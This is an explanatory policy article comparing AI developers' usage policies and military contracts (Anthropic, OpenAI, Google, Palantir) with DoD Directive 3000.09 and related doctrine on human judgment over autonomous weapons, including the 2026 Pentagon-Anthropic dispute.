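# Human oversight of military AI: how company terms and military doctrine differ

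## How does one AI model come under both company rules and military rules?

Human oversight of military AI means the requirements that keep people in charge of, and accountable for, what armed forces do with AI, especially when they use force. Armed forces write such requirements for themselves, but commercial developers now sell them general-purpose language models and attach their own conditions. An officer who uses one of these models can therefore be subject to two sets of rules written for different purposes.

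The overlap became public in February 2026. The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War, wanted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to accept "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use a model for any legal purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (those that select and engage targets with no human involved), and on February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

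### From the developer to the officer

Claude's route into DoD shows how the two sets of rules meet. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that US defence and intelligence agencies would have access to Claude. Anthropic supplied the model, and AWS supplied the cloud, including SageMaker, its managed service for running machine-learning models. Palantir, a software contractor, put Claude inside its AI Platform, on servers with the accreditation DoD requires for data classified up to Secret. A contractor that builds another company's model into a military system, as Palantir did, is called an integrator. An officer who uses Claude this way opens a Palantir product and may never deal with Anthropic.

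The first document in the chain is the usage policy, a company's published rules on what customers may do with its model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who come through a cloud provider or reseller and the end users of other companies' products that include Claude. The policy is binding because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* incorporate it and allow customers and their users to use the service only in compliance with it. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, suspend, or end their access.

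The terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* give cloud customers Anthropic's permission to use Claude, including in products they offer to their own users. That permission is also subject to the usage policy. These public terms show the ordinary arrangement, but the 2024 announcement involved a different Amazon service, so the terms for classified access may differ.

When an integrator such as Palantir supplies the model, the AI company's rules may not bind the military user. A contract binds only its parties, and the parties to Palantir's standard licence agreement are Palantir and the body that places the order. Anthropic can hold Palantir to the terms Palantir has signed and can withdraw the model. But Anthropic's conditions bind the military user only if Palantir includes them in its own agreement with the government, or if the government signs an agreement with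 Anthropic directly. Palantir's terms for British government customers take the second approach for some third-party content, which the customer may use only under a separate agreement with the third party. The 2024 announcement did not disclose how the American contracts dealt with this.

*AIP security and privacy*, part of the general product documentation from the integrator, Palantir, tells customers that no staff of an outside company hosting a model can see users' prompts or the answers they receive. If the same holds on military systems, a developer could have valid terms but little way of knowing whether anyone followed them. The platform also carries models from several developers, and Palantir's *Supported LLMs* lists xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. An administrator who switches from one developer's model to another's may change the company terms that apply to a task without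 changing the task or the military rules that apply to it.

DoD can also contract directly with a model's developer instead of going through an integrator. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) distinguishes developers that hold a prime contract with DoD from those that work as subcontractors, and Anthropic has sold both ways. Anthropic's first direct agreement with DoD dates to 2025, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which gives only Anthropic's side of its lawsuit against the government. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements, each worth up to $200 million.

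When a company deals directly with the government, they also negotiate a contract, which can change the usage policy a great deal. Anthropic's policy says the company may tailor restrictions for a government customer if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes how, in 2024, Anthropic let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis but kept its general ban on the design or use of weapons. The complaint describes a government addendum to the policy and Claude Gov models that refuse fewer requests about classified documents or military operations.

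What a particular officer may do with Claude depends on the government customer's contract, so the public policy is a poor guide. The policy bans operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Read alone, this suggests that Claude can have no part in choosing targets. But by early 2026 Anthropic was prepared to give up most of its restrictions on DoD and insisted on keeping two.

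### What force each document has

Once the military has a model, government rules apply to the people who use it. These rules differ from the company's rules, and from one another, in who must obey them and who can set them aside.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can change it or set it aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer | Customers and users who accept it by contract | The developer |
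| Negotiated contract | The developer or integrator, with the government | The parties | The parties, by agreement |
| DoD Directive 3000.09 | DoD | DoD organisations and their personnel | DoD, which can rewrite it or waive parts of it |
| Doctrine | The Joint Staff and the armed services | Commanders and staffs, as guidance | The issuing body; a commander may depart from it for good reason |
| Rules of engagement | Senior civilian and military authorities | The forces under them, as orders | The authority that issued them |
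| Law of war | States, through treaties and custom | States and individuals | No company or department |

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. DoD issued the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the White House gave the department 90 days to review and update it. The directive applies to the military departments, the combatant commands and all other DoD organisations, from a weapon's design through to its use. It places no direct duty on Anthropic or Palantir, but it affects contractors as a customer's requirement, because DoD is not supposed to field a weapon that fails it. The directive also does not cover other parts of the government. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's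 *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it leaves out the CIA, which has taken part in armed drone operations in other countries.

*The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen's expert comment for the University of Oxford, stresses that the directive is internal policy and not a statute. DoD can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review that some autonomous weapons must otherwise pass. Congress has mostly required notification. Under the laws listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and Congress must also be notified of waivers. Rosen argues that companies stepped into this gap with usage policies, and that contracts are a bad substitute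 for public rules.

Doctrine is the armed forces' published guidance on how to plan and fight. It includes the manuals on the targeting cycle, which runs from a commander's objectives through finding, checking and striking targets to assessing the result. Commanders normally follow doctrine, but it leaves room for their judgment. Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. They leave less room for judgment, and a soldier who breaks them can face military discipline. Both doctrine and rules of engagement rest on the law of war, which is made up of treaties and customary law. Among other things, it forbids attacks on civilians and requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to comply with the law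 of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement.

Both sets of rules apply at once. A contract can forbid uses that the law permits, as Anthropic wanted its contract to keep doing, but it cannot permit uses that the law forbids. An "any lawful use" term removes the contract's extra prohibitions and leaves the government's own rules to limit how the model is used. The customer can amend some of those rules, including the directive.

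### Weapons, decision support and the loop

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems and explicitly excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It refers to the DoD Dictionary for the definition of "weapon system", and the dictionary's long-standing entry includes one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel needed to make them work. A missile with its launcher and crew clearly fits that definition, but it is much less clear whether a language model that reads intelligence reports on a headquarters server does.

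Most of the military work for which Anthropic says its models are used, such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, looks more like decision support, in which software finds, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s and explains them through the "OODA loop", a military account of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The software first turns raw intelligence into a coherent picture of the situation. It then generates possible courses of action, evaluates them and ranks them for the person deciding. Older systems relied on hand-written rules, while newer ones learn patterns from data. Developers also advertise language models for drafting the accompanying briefings and reports.

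As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that DoD was running Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon system. But *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, from the news site Transformer, notes that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often carry a small vision model on board while other processing happens in the cloud, so a large model can contribute to an attack from a distant data centre. According to Just Security, autonomy may come to lie more in the network connecting the weapons than in any single weapon, which would strain a policy organised around the weapon system.

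Public debate mostly uses another vocabulary, which sorts weapons by where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of decisions:

- **Human in the loop:** a person selects the target, and the weapon engages only what that person selected.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon can select and engage targets by itself, while a person supervises and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** once someone has activated the weapon, it selects and engages targets without further intervention.

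The Congressional Research Service matches these to the directive's semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapon systems. The match is useful, but DoD's own standard in the directive is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not that they must have a "human in the loop". A weapon with no human in the loop can meet this standard because a commander can exercise that judgment beforehand, by studying the situation and deciding to send the weapon to operate alone.

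The loop terms can also describe how a force uses a weapon, rather than what the weapon can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts a human in the loop. The same aircraft could fit either term, depending on its orders and settings.

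### One strike under three sets of rules

Suppose a language model on an intelligence platform reads a night's reports and ranks a dozen possible targets. An officer looks at the list and approves the third entry. A missile battery with no connection to the model then fires at that target.

A lawyer at the company that made the model would start with how the customer used it. The lawyer would ask whether the contract allows the customer to rank targets with the model and, if it forbids only fully autonomous weapons, whether the officer's approval takes this strike outside the ban. The lawyer would have no particular reason to consider the type of missile.

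A DoD official applying Directive 3000.09 would first ask whether the missile, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This missile goes where a person sent it, so it is at most semi-autonomous. The official may not review the AI model unless they treat the ranking software as part of the weapon system.

An officer working from the targeting manual would judge the decision by whether someone with the authority to approve the target did so at the proper step of the targeting cycle, after checking it against the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and the law of war. For this purpose, the model's list is one more piece of intelligence to check.

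## What does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require?

Directive 3000.09 sets a design standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, requires DoD to test them, and requires senior officials to approve some of them. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Even officers who work with these rules have got them wrong. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from a Washington think tank, quotes an army colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons, who said in 2021 that DoD policy gave the military no authority to take the human out of the loop. The policy contained no such rule, and it did not require senior approval for some of the defences his office dealt with.

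### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". The 2012 version used "human operator" instead. The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so software cannot fill the role.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed to let operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive counts it as autonomous because it can fire without their approval.

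A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This definition depends on the weapon's intended use, whereas an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do. The Altius drone, which can do more by itself than its operators let it do, arguably fits both definitions.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by the function it performs, not by how sophisticated its software is, as the United States explained in a 2024 submission to the United Nations. CSIS gives the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that circles an area for up to nine hours, waits for a radar signal that matches its onboard library, and attacks the source. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon even though it needs no machine learning to do this. A missile that used the most advanced AI only to steer better would not count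 as autonomous under the directive.

Much therefore depends on what "select" means. The 2023 glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The Department of Defense's 2012 text defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. A determination is a decision, but an identification may not be, because image-recognition software also identifies things, and the directive elsewhere allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify "potential targets". The two passages are consistent only if "for engagement" means that selecting a target includes deciding to attack it. On that reading, the software in a semi-autonomous weapon may report that an object is a tank, while a person decides whether to attack it. The directive does not explain the change of word.

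The glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It does not define "engage" itself, but the word presumably means using force.

The 2023 version also added a definition of "specific target group," which is a discrete group of potential targets such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify. If an operator sends a missile against four tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft has just found, the missile can choose among the four and still be semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if the operator told it to find and destroy any tank of that model in the valley. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, called this the most significant clarification in the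 new text. He thought the undefined term had caused considerable confusion. Some confusion remains because, as Just Security points out, DoD has not explained how tightly bound a group must be, for instance whether a tank formation still qualifies once it scatters.

A semi-autonomous weapon may still do a great deal by itself. The directive lets designers automate functions related to an engagement, including:

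- acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets;
- cueing potential targets to operators, which means drawing an operator's attention to them;
- prioritising targets that an operator has selected;
- timing when to fire;
- terminal guidance, which steers the weapon onto a selected target at the end of its flight.

The list is open-ended, but the operator must keep control over the decision to select targets. A system that showed an operator twenty vehicles and highlighted one would still be semi-autonomous if the operator chose the target. The definition sets no minimum for how long the operator must look or how much they must know.

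The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target only after launch. For these, the directive relies on tactics, requiring the crew to fire in a way that maximises the probability that only targets the operator selected are in the sensor's view when it switches on. The crew's aim and timing therefore limit how well the operator's selection determines what the missile hits.

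### Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force

The directive's central standard requires DoD to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre notes that DoD kept this wording in 2023, and that changing it would have been very significant because US diplomats had based their position at the United Nations on it.

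The standard's wording, "designed to allow", requires the people who develop the weapon to make judgment possible. A weapon could meet this standard even if its operator is careless. Other paragraphs cover the exercise of judgment. The military departments must certify that they have trained operators to exercise it, and those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use "appropriate care".

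The directive assigns the judgment to "commanders and operators" without dividing it between them. A commander might decide to send an autonomous weapon into an area, and an operator might only launch it. The developer of a model inside the weapon has no part in this judgment.

"Human judgment" differs from human control. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for a United Nations meeting, illustrates the difference with an operator who controls every part of a weapon but exercises "little, if any, judgment" because he or she approves its recommended strikes by reflexively pressing a button. Automation can also help judgment, according to the paper, by taking over basic tasks and giving the operator more time to understand the situation. The paper gives the example of a US Air Force system that takes over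 an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot briefly has less control, but the aircraft does what the pilot would want.

The directive requires people to exercise judgment over "the use of force", which is broader than the choice of each target. The Congressional Research Service describes this as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a commander's decision before launch can count.

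The directive limits when and where a weapon can act on the earlier decision. The weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain more input from an operator. The 2012 text limited only the time. Scharre concludes from the new wording that DoD cannot field a weapon with no bounds in time and geography. Time matters, according to the 2018 paper, because the two sides might agree a ceasefire after a commander has authorised an attack, and even a strike on the authorised target could then be an unintended engagement.

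The word "appropriate" has caused the most argument. In April 2016, countries met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Many wanted to require "meaningful human control". In the US delegation's opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) objected that this term was subjective and hard to understand. He preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because the relationship between people and a weapon continues throughout its development and use and is "not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". According to Reaching Critical Will, which reported on the meeting for campaigners, the United States argued that no single standard fits every case and that states need "flexible policy standards".

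According to the 2018 paper, the right amount of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and functions of a single weapon. Phalanx, a US defensive gun system, shoots at incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. If the crew had to approve each shot, some missiles would get through, so less human involvement may be more appropriate there.

Critics accept that weapons differ but doubt that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" restrains anyone. Reaching Critical Will could not tell how much judgment the United States thought an individual attack needed. Ten years later, Just Security still found no formal or agreed definition, though it thought "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous. Meier objects that "meaningful" is subjective, but so is "appropriate", the word he prefers. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*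 (2026), an article by two researchers on a West Point law site, accepts that flexibility has military value but warns that judgment can become a formality when operators face more recommendations than they can examine. It calls for minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

Critics are right that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague. Two officials could disagree about whether the same drone allows enough judgment, and they could not tell from the directive's wording which of them was wrong. But the directive also requires designers to meet the limits on time and area, test the weapon under realistic conditions, and give operators an interface they can understand and use to switch functions on and off. DoD decides whether all this amounts to an "appropriate" level. The military department that develops a weapon makes the first assessment,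 and for some autonomous weapons three senior officials must agree.

### How the senior review works

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapon systems. All of these are exempt from its senior review and human-judgment standard, so a cyber weapon that chose its own targets would be exempt however little judgment it left to people. The law of war and other DoD policies still apply.

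All weapons the directive covers must meet the human-judgment standard and undergo testing, but many are exempt from senior review. The 2023 revision changed which weapons are exempt.

| Weapon and use | Senior review in the 2012 text | Senior review in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Not needed | Not needed, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised weapon defending a base, vehicle or ship with people in it against a sudden or overwhelming attack | Not needed if it does not select people as targets | Not needed if it selects only equipment; it may now be somewhere other than the base or vehicle it defends |
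| Operator-supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Needed | Not needed if it selects only equipment |
| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, on equipment | Not needed | Not needed |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Needed | Needed, unless an earlier approval covers it |

None of the exemptions covers autonomous weapons that select people as targets, so any such weapon within the directive's scope needs the review. The revision loosened the rules for weapons that defend uncrewed systems. Scharre observes that DoD can now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, on an uncrewed ship without special approval, and that this exemption is not limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks.

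The 2012 text also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets if they lost contact with their operator. The 2023 text does not include this rule. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its radio link failed would now count as having an autonomous mode, and DoD would have to send it to senior review.

The directive also requires acquisition officials to record why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before it enters service. According to Scharre, the old process did not require this record, so a programme could reach the end without anyone asking whether the weapon was exempt. Programme staff who are unsure can consult a working group of officials from policy, engineering, testing, legal and military offices, which advises but does not make the decision.

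If a weapon needs the review, it goes through it twice. The first comes before formal development, the stage at which DoD commits to building the weapon after early design work. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that:

1. the design allows appropriate human judgment in the way the military plans to use the weapon;
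2. the weapon will keep to the intended time and area;
3. the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
4. the design keeps the likelihood and consequences of failure low;
5. plans exist for realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts;
6. plans exist to follow DoD's ethical principles for AI, if the weapon contains any;
7. lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

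The second review comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operations. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. For this review, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the other two officials stay the same. By then, tests must have shown that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment with the actual weapon, training and doctrine, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. DoD must also have a way to monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail, and lawyers must have finished the full legal review.

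Under the directive, some risk of failure is acceptable. In the 2023 glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The same revision replaced a requirement that testing "ensure" proper performance with one that it "provide sufficient confidence", wording that Scharre regards as softer.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ substantially from what the officials approved. In 2022, CSIS asked whether every retraining of a machine-learning model would restart the process, and warned that this could make the process impossible to complete. Under the 2023 directive, the answer depends on whether the retraining makes the weapon "substantially" different, which is again for DoD to decide.

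The 2023 revision also loosened the limits on the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the review for urgent military need. The 2012 text required three senior officials to request a waiver, and the waiver could not remove the legal review. Since 2023, any one of four officials can request it, and the clause no longer makes an exception for the legal review. Scharre calls the clause an escape from the approval process. However, it covers only the approval requirement and the section that sets out the review. A weapon that received a waiver would still have to meet the human-judgment standard and undergo the military departments' separate legal review, because the directive sets out those requirements elsewhere.

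### What the public knows about reviews

DoD has disclosed almost nothing about how it has used the senior review process. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. CSIS reported in 2022 that no DoD organisation had tried to obtain an approval, and took this as a sign of how demanding the process was. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, offers another explanation, which is that some DoD leaders treated the review as a barrier to autonomous weapons in practice, although the policy did not prohibit any.

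DoD's answers changed after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop repeatedly asked whether any weapon had gone through the review, and DoD declined to comment on any particular system. One senior DoD expert on autonomy told the outlet in August 2023 that the process had started, but would not give details because they were classified.

Congress may know more than the public about which weapons have been approved. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law passed for the 2025 fiscal year requires an annual report to the defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. DoD has not said publicly whether it has approved any, so the public cannot tell whether there have been several approvals or none. Just Security found no reports in 2026 that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, and no statement from DoD that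 it had not.

### Did the January 2026 memo remove the human-judgment requirement?

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) alleged that a DoD memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. If so, the directive would have lost its central standard weeks before the dispute with Anthropic became public. Human Rights Watch did not cite a passage from the memo. According to Kahn, it had misread the directive before, when it called the 2012 version a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. That version did not restrict their development or use.

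The memo is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. Its public text never mentions Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapon systems as a category, or human judgment. It puts great weight on speed, directing the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" and listing testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". One of its projects would develop AI agents for work that extends "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Human Rights Watch had reason to see a change of attitude in the memo, but that change does not remove any of the directive's requirements.

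The memo also calls for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. Such terms leave DoD's own rules, including Directive 3000.09, in place. Defense One (2026) therefore overstated their effect when it took them to mean that military AI would now have to meet only the ordinary legal standard for using force.

The Secretary of Defense could presumably change Directive 3000.09 by memo, since the Deputy Secretary approved both versions and the Secretary outranks the Deputy. FAS's *Defense Department*, a reference page on the department's documents, also describes directives as broad policy that contains what legislation, the President or the Secretary requires. But the memo would have to identify what it was changing, and this strategy memo does not. DoD has also changed the directive more formally in the past, publishing a numbered change in 2017 and reissuing the whole text in 2023.

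Later public evidence is also against the claim. Under the 30-day notification law, a change made on January 9 would have required notice to the defence committees by early February. On March 26, the Congressional Research Service still described the human-judgment requirement as current policy and dated the latest update to January 2023. The Lieber Institute article reports that US diplomats in Geneva repeated that weapons must allow appropriate levels of human judgment in early March, the same week that Human Rights Watch published its claim. The White House also treated the directive as in force when it later ordered an update. The memo has a classified annex, however, which could contain more.

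The memo does, however, set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements", which may include those in Directive 3000.09 because the directive is not a statute. Under the directive, only the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, and only for urgent military need. The memo sets no such test for the board and does not explain which rule prevails if the two conflict. It places the board under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. It also orders DoD's chief AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the new strategy, but does not specify whether that includes the directive.

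Congress now requires DoD to notify it of any waiver issued under Directive 3000.09. If the board instead waived part of the directive under the memo's authority, DoD could argue that this requirement didn't apply.

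## What do AI companies require of the human?

Companies that sell language models to DoD mostly list forbidden uses and say very little about what the officer in charge must do. Anthropic doesn't allow Claude to run a weapon with no human in the loop. OpenAI defers to the government's rules on human control. Google, according to press reports, asks for "appropriate" human oversight. None of these conditions sets a minimum time for looking at a target or lists what the person approving it must know.

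Some companies' terms are better documented than others'. Anthropic publishes its usage policy but not its contract with DoD, so outsiders have to infer its limit on fully autonomous weapons from its public statements, mostly by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces part of the company's contract, with commentary. Only press reports give the wording of Google's contract, and these seem to rely on one outlet, The Information.

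| Terms | What DoD or another customer may not do with the model | What the human must do | When | Whose standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy, in force since November 12, 2026 | Design, build or test weapons, or operate software for targeting, fire control or engagement | Nothing; a person's approval does not lift the ban | At every stage | Anthropic's |
| Anthropic's limit for DoD, as Amodei stated it on February 26, 2026 | Power a weapon that selects and engages targets with humans entirely out of the loop | Take some part | Not specified | Anthropic's |
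| OpenAI's contract, published in part on February 28, 2026 | "Independently direct" autonomous weapons where government rules require human control | Keep whatever control those rules require | Whenever they require it | Law, regulation and DoD policy |
| Google's contract, April 2026 (press reports only) | Use it for autonomous weapons, including target selection, without human oversight and control | Exercise "appropriate" oversight and control | Not specified | Undefined |

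### Anthropic's public ban and its narrower limit for the military

Anthropic's policy ruled out weapons before the company had any military business. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred customers from using Claude to help "utilize weapons" and businesses from using it for "battlefield management applications". Later wording focused on making weapons. In April 2026, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a third-party record of the policy, listed bans on designing or developing "weaponization and delivery processes" and on evading the controls on buying weapons.

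The phrase "targeting, fire control, or engagement" first appears in the latest version of Anthropic's policy, so it was not in force when DoD and Anthropic fell out in February. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions since September 2023. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, so the company may think its older wording also covered targeting.

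Anthropic's current policy bars anyone from using Claude to design or test a weapon, fit one to a drone, or operate the software that aims and fires it. If a program counts as targeting software, using Claude to operate it breaks the policy even if an officer checks every output. A separate rule still bans "battlefield management", which Anthropic lists beside facial recognition as a way of tracking people without their consent. Armies track enemy soldiers without consent, so this rule makes more sense for ordinary commercial customers, with armed forces left to negotiate their own.

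The policy's most exact requirements for human oversight are for uses that don't involve weapons. If a lender uses Claude to recommend refusing a loan, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. If Claude steers a vehicle or drone around people without someone approving each move, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. A controller independent of the model must enforce any limits needed for safety, such as speed or operating area.

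Under these ordinary terms, an army lorry controlled by Claude and carrying rations would need a supervisor with a working stop button, even though Directive 3000.09 exempts unarmed vehicles. An armed lorry would fall under the weapons ban. A contract that lifted the ban would need its own rules for human oversight, because the public policy has no such rules for weapons.

Anthropic's 2024 exceptions for selected agencies covered foreign intelligence work such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. At first the exceptions applied only to models at "AI Safety Level 2", a low level on the company's scale of how dangerous a model could be. By February 2026 the company had moved from permitting a short list of uses to permitting all lawful uses except two.

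One of those two is fully autonomous weapons, which *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". But the statement calls partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". Transformer describes one of the drones operating there, the Bumblebee. Once a human has selected the target, it can carry out the rest of the attack by itself, including the final strike. So it seems to be enough for Anthropic that a person selects the target.

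It is less clear whether Anthropic would permit a weapon that picks its own targets while a supervisor watches, ready to stop it. The directive counts such a weapon as autonomous, but its supervisor is not out of the loop entirely. Amodei also did not say how closely the person must pay attention. Read literally, his words would permit a weapon whose operator approved every strike without looking.

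Anthropic's conduct also suggests it reads its limit narrowly. According to Transformer, the company reportedly made a pitch in a $100 million DoD prize challenge to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. If so, it presumably saw no conflict with its limit because a person would still give the orders.

A week after his first statement, Amodei (2026) added in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the exceptions concern "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions, which he regards as the military's business. Anthropic claims a say over whether Claude may power a class of weapon, but not over whether a particular strike should go ahead.

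### What does OpenAI's clause forbid?

Suppose DoD's senior officials have approved a drone that hunts tanks across a valley without an operator. Anthropic's limit would still keep Claude from running it, because the limit applies whatever DoD policy permits. To tell whether OpenAI's contract allows this use, someone would first have to establish what DoD policy requires.

OpenAI states its red line without conditions: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract lets DoD use the models "for all lawful purposes", and its ban is narrower than the red line. It bars DoD only from using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons", and only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The word "direct" is OpenAI's own, whereas the directive defines autonomous weapons by whether they "select and engage" targets. It is uncertain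 whether a model that only selects targets would be "directing" the weapon.

The clause has no effect unless some rule requires human control of an autonomous weapon. The obvious source for such a rule is Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites. The directive requires weapons to allow human judgment, but the Congressional Research Service stresses that this does not mean manual control. The only decision the directive reserves for the operator's control is target selection, and only for semi-autonomous weapons. Read literally, the clause forbids nothing that the directive allows, and it omits the directive's central standard.

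The clause might also apply because of other rules. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, for example, DoD promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. DoD's lawyers could also read the law of war as requiring human control in some attacks. That seems unlikely to happen often, since American diplomats have argued in Geneva against a requirement of "meaningful human control".

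"Human control" could also be read more generously as shorthand for whatever human involvement DoD requires. DoD then could not let a model direct an autonomous weapon unless commanders and operators could exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, a standard DoD already imposes on itself. The contract would still add something, because OpenAI could terminate it over a breach and because, in the company's view, it binds DoD to the policies of early 2026 even if they change.

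The same clause stops DoD from using the model to take over "other high-stakes decisions" that need a human decision-maker's approval under the same law and policies. In a headquarters, this restriction may matter more than the wording on weapons. If DoD policy requires a particular commander to approve a strike, a model cannot give that approval, whatever weapon the force uses. Here too, the government decides which decisions need human approval.

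The contract then restates the directive's requirement for realistic testing before anyone deploys AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. That sentence covers AI in general, not only OpenAI's, but its inclusion suggests that the parties did not rule out using AI in such weapons.

OpenAI does not rely on this wording alone. It says publicly that DoD could not use its models to power autonomous weapons, partly for technical reasons. It runs the models in the cloud under safety software that it controls, refuses to supply versions without safety training, and keeps staff with security clearances involved, who are supposed to help catch breaches. It also does not install models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, so models provided only through the cloud could not power one.

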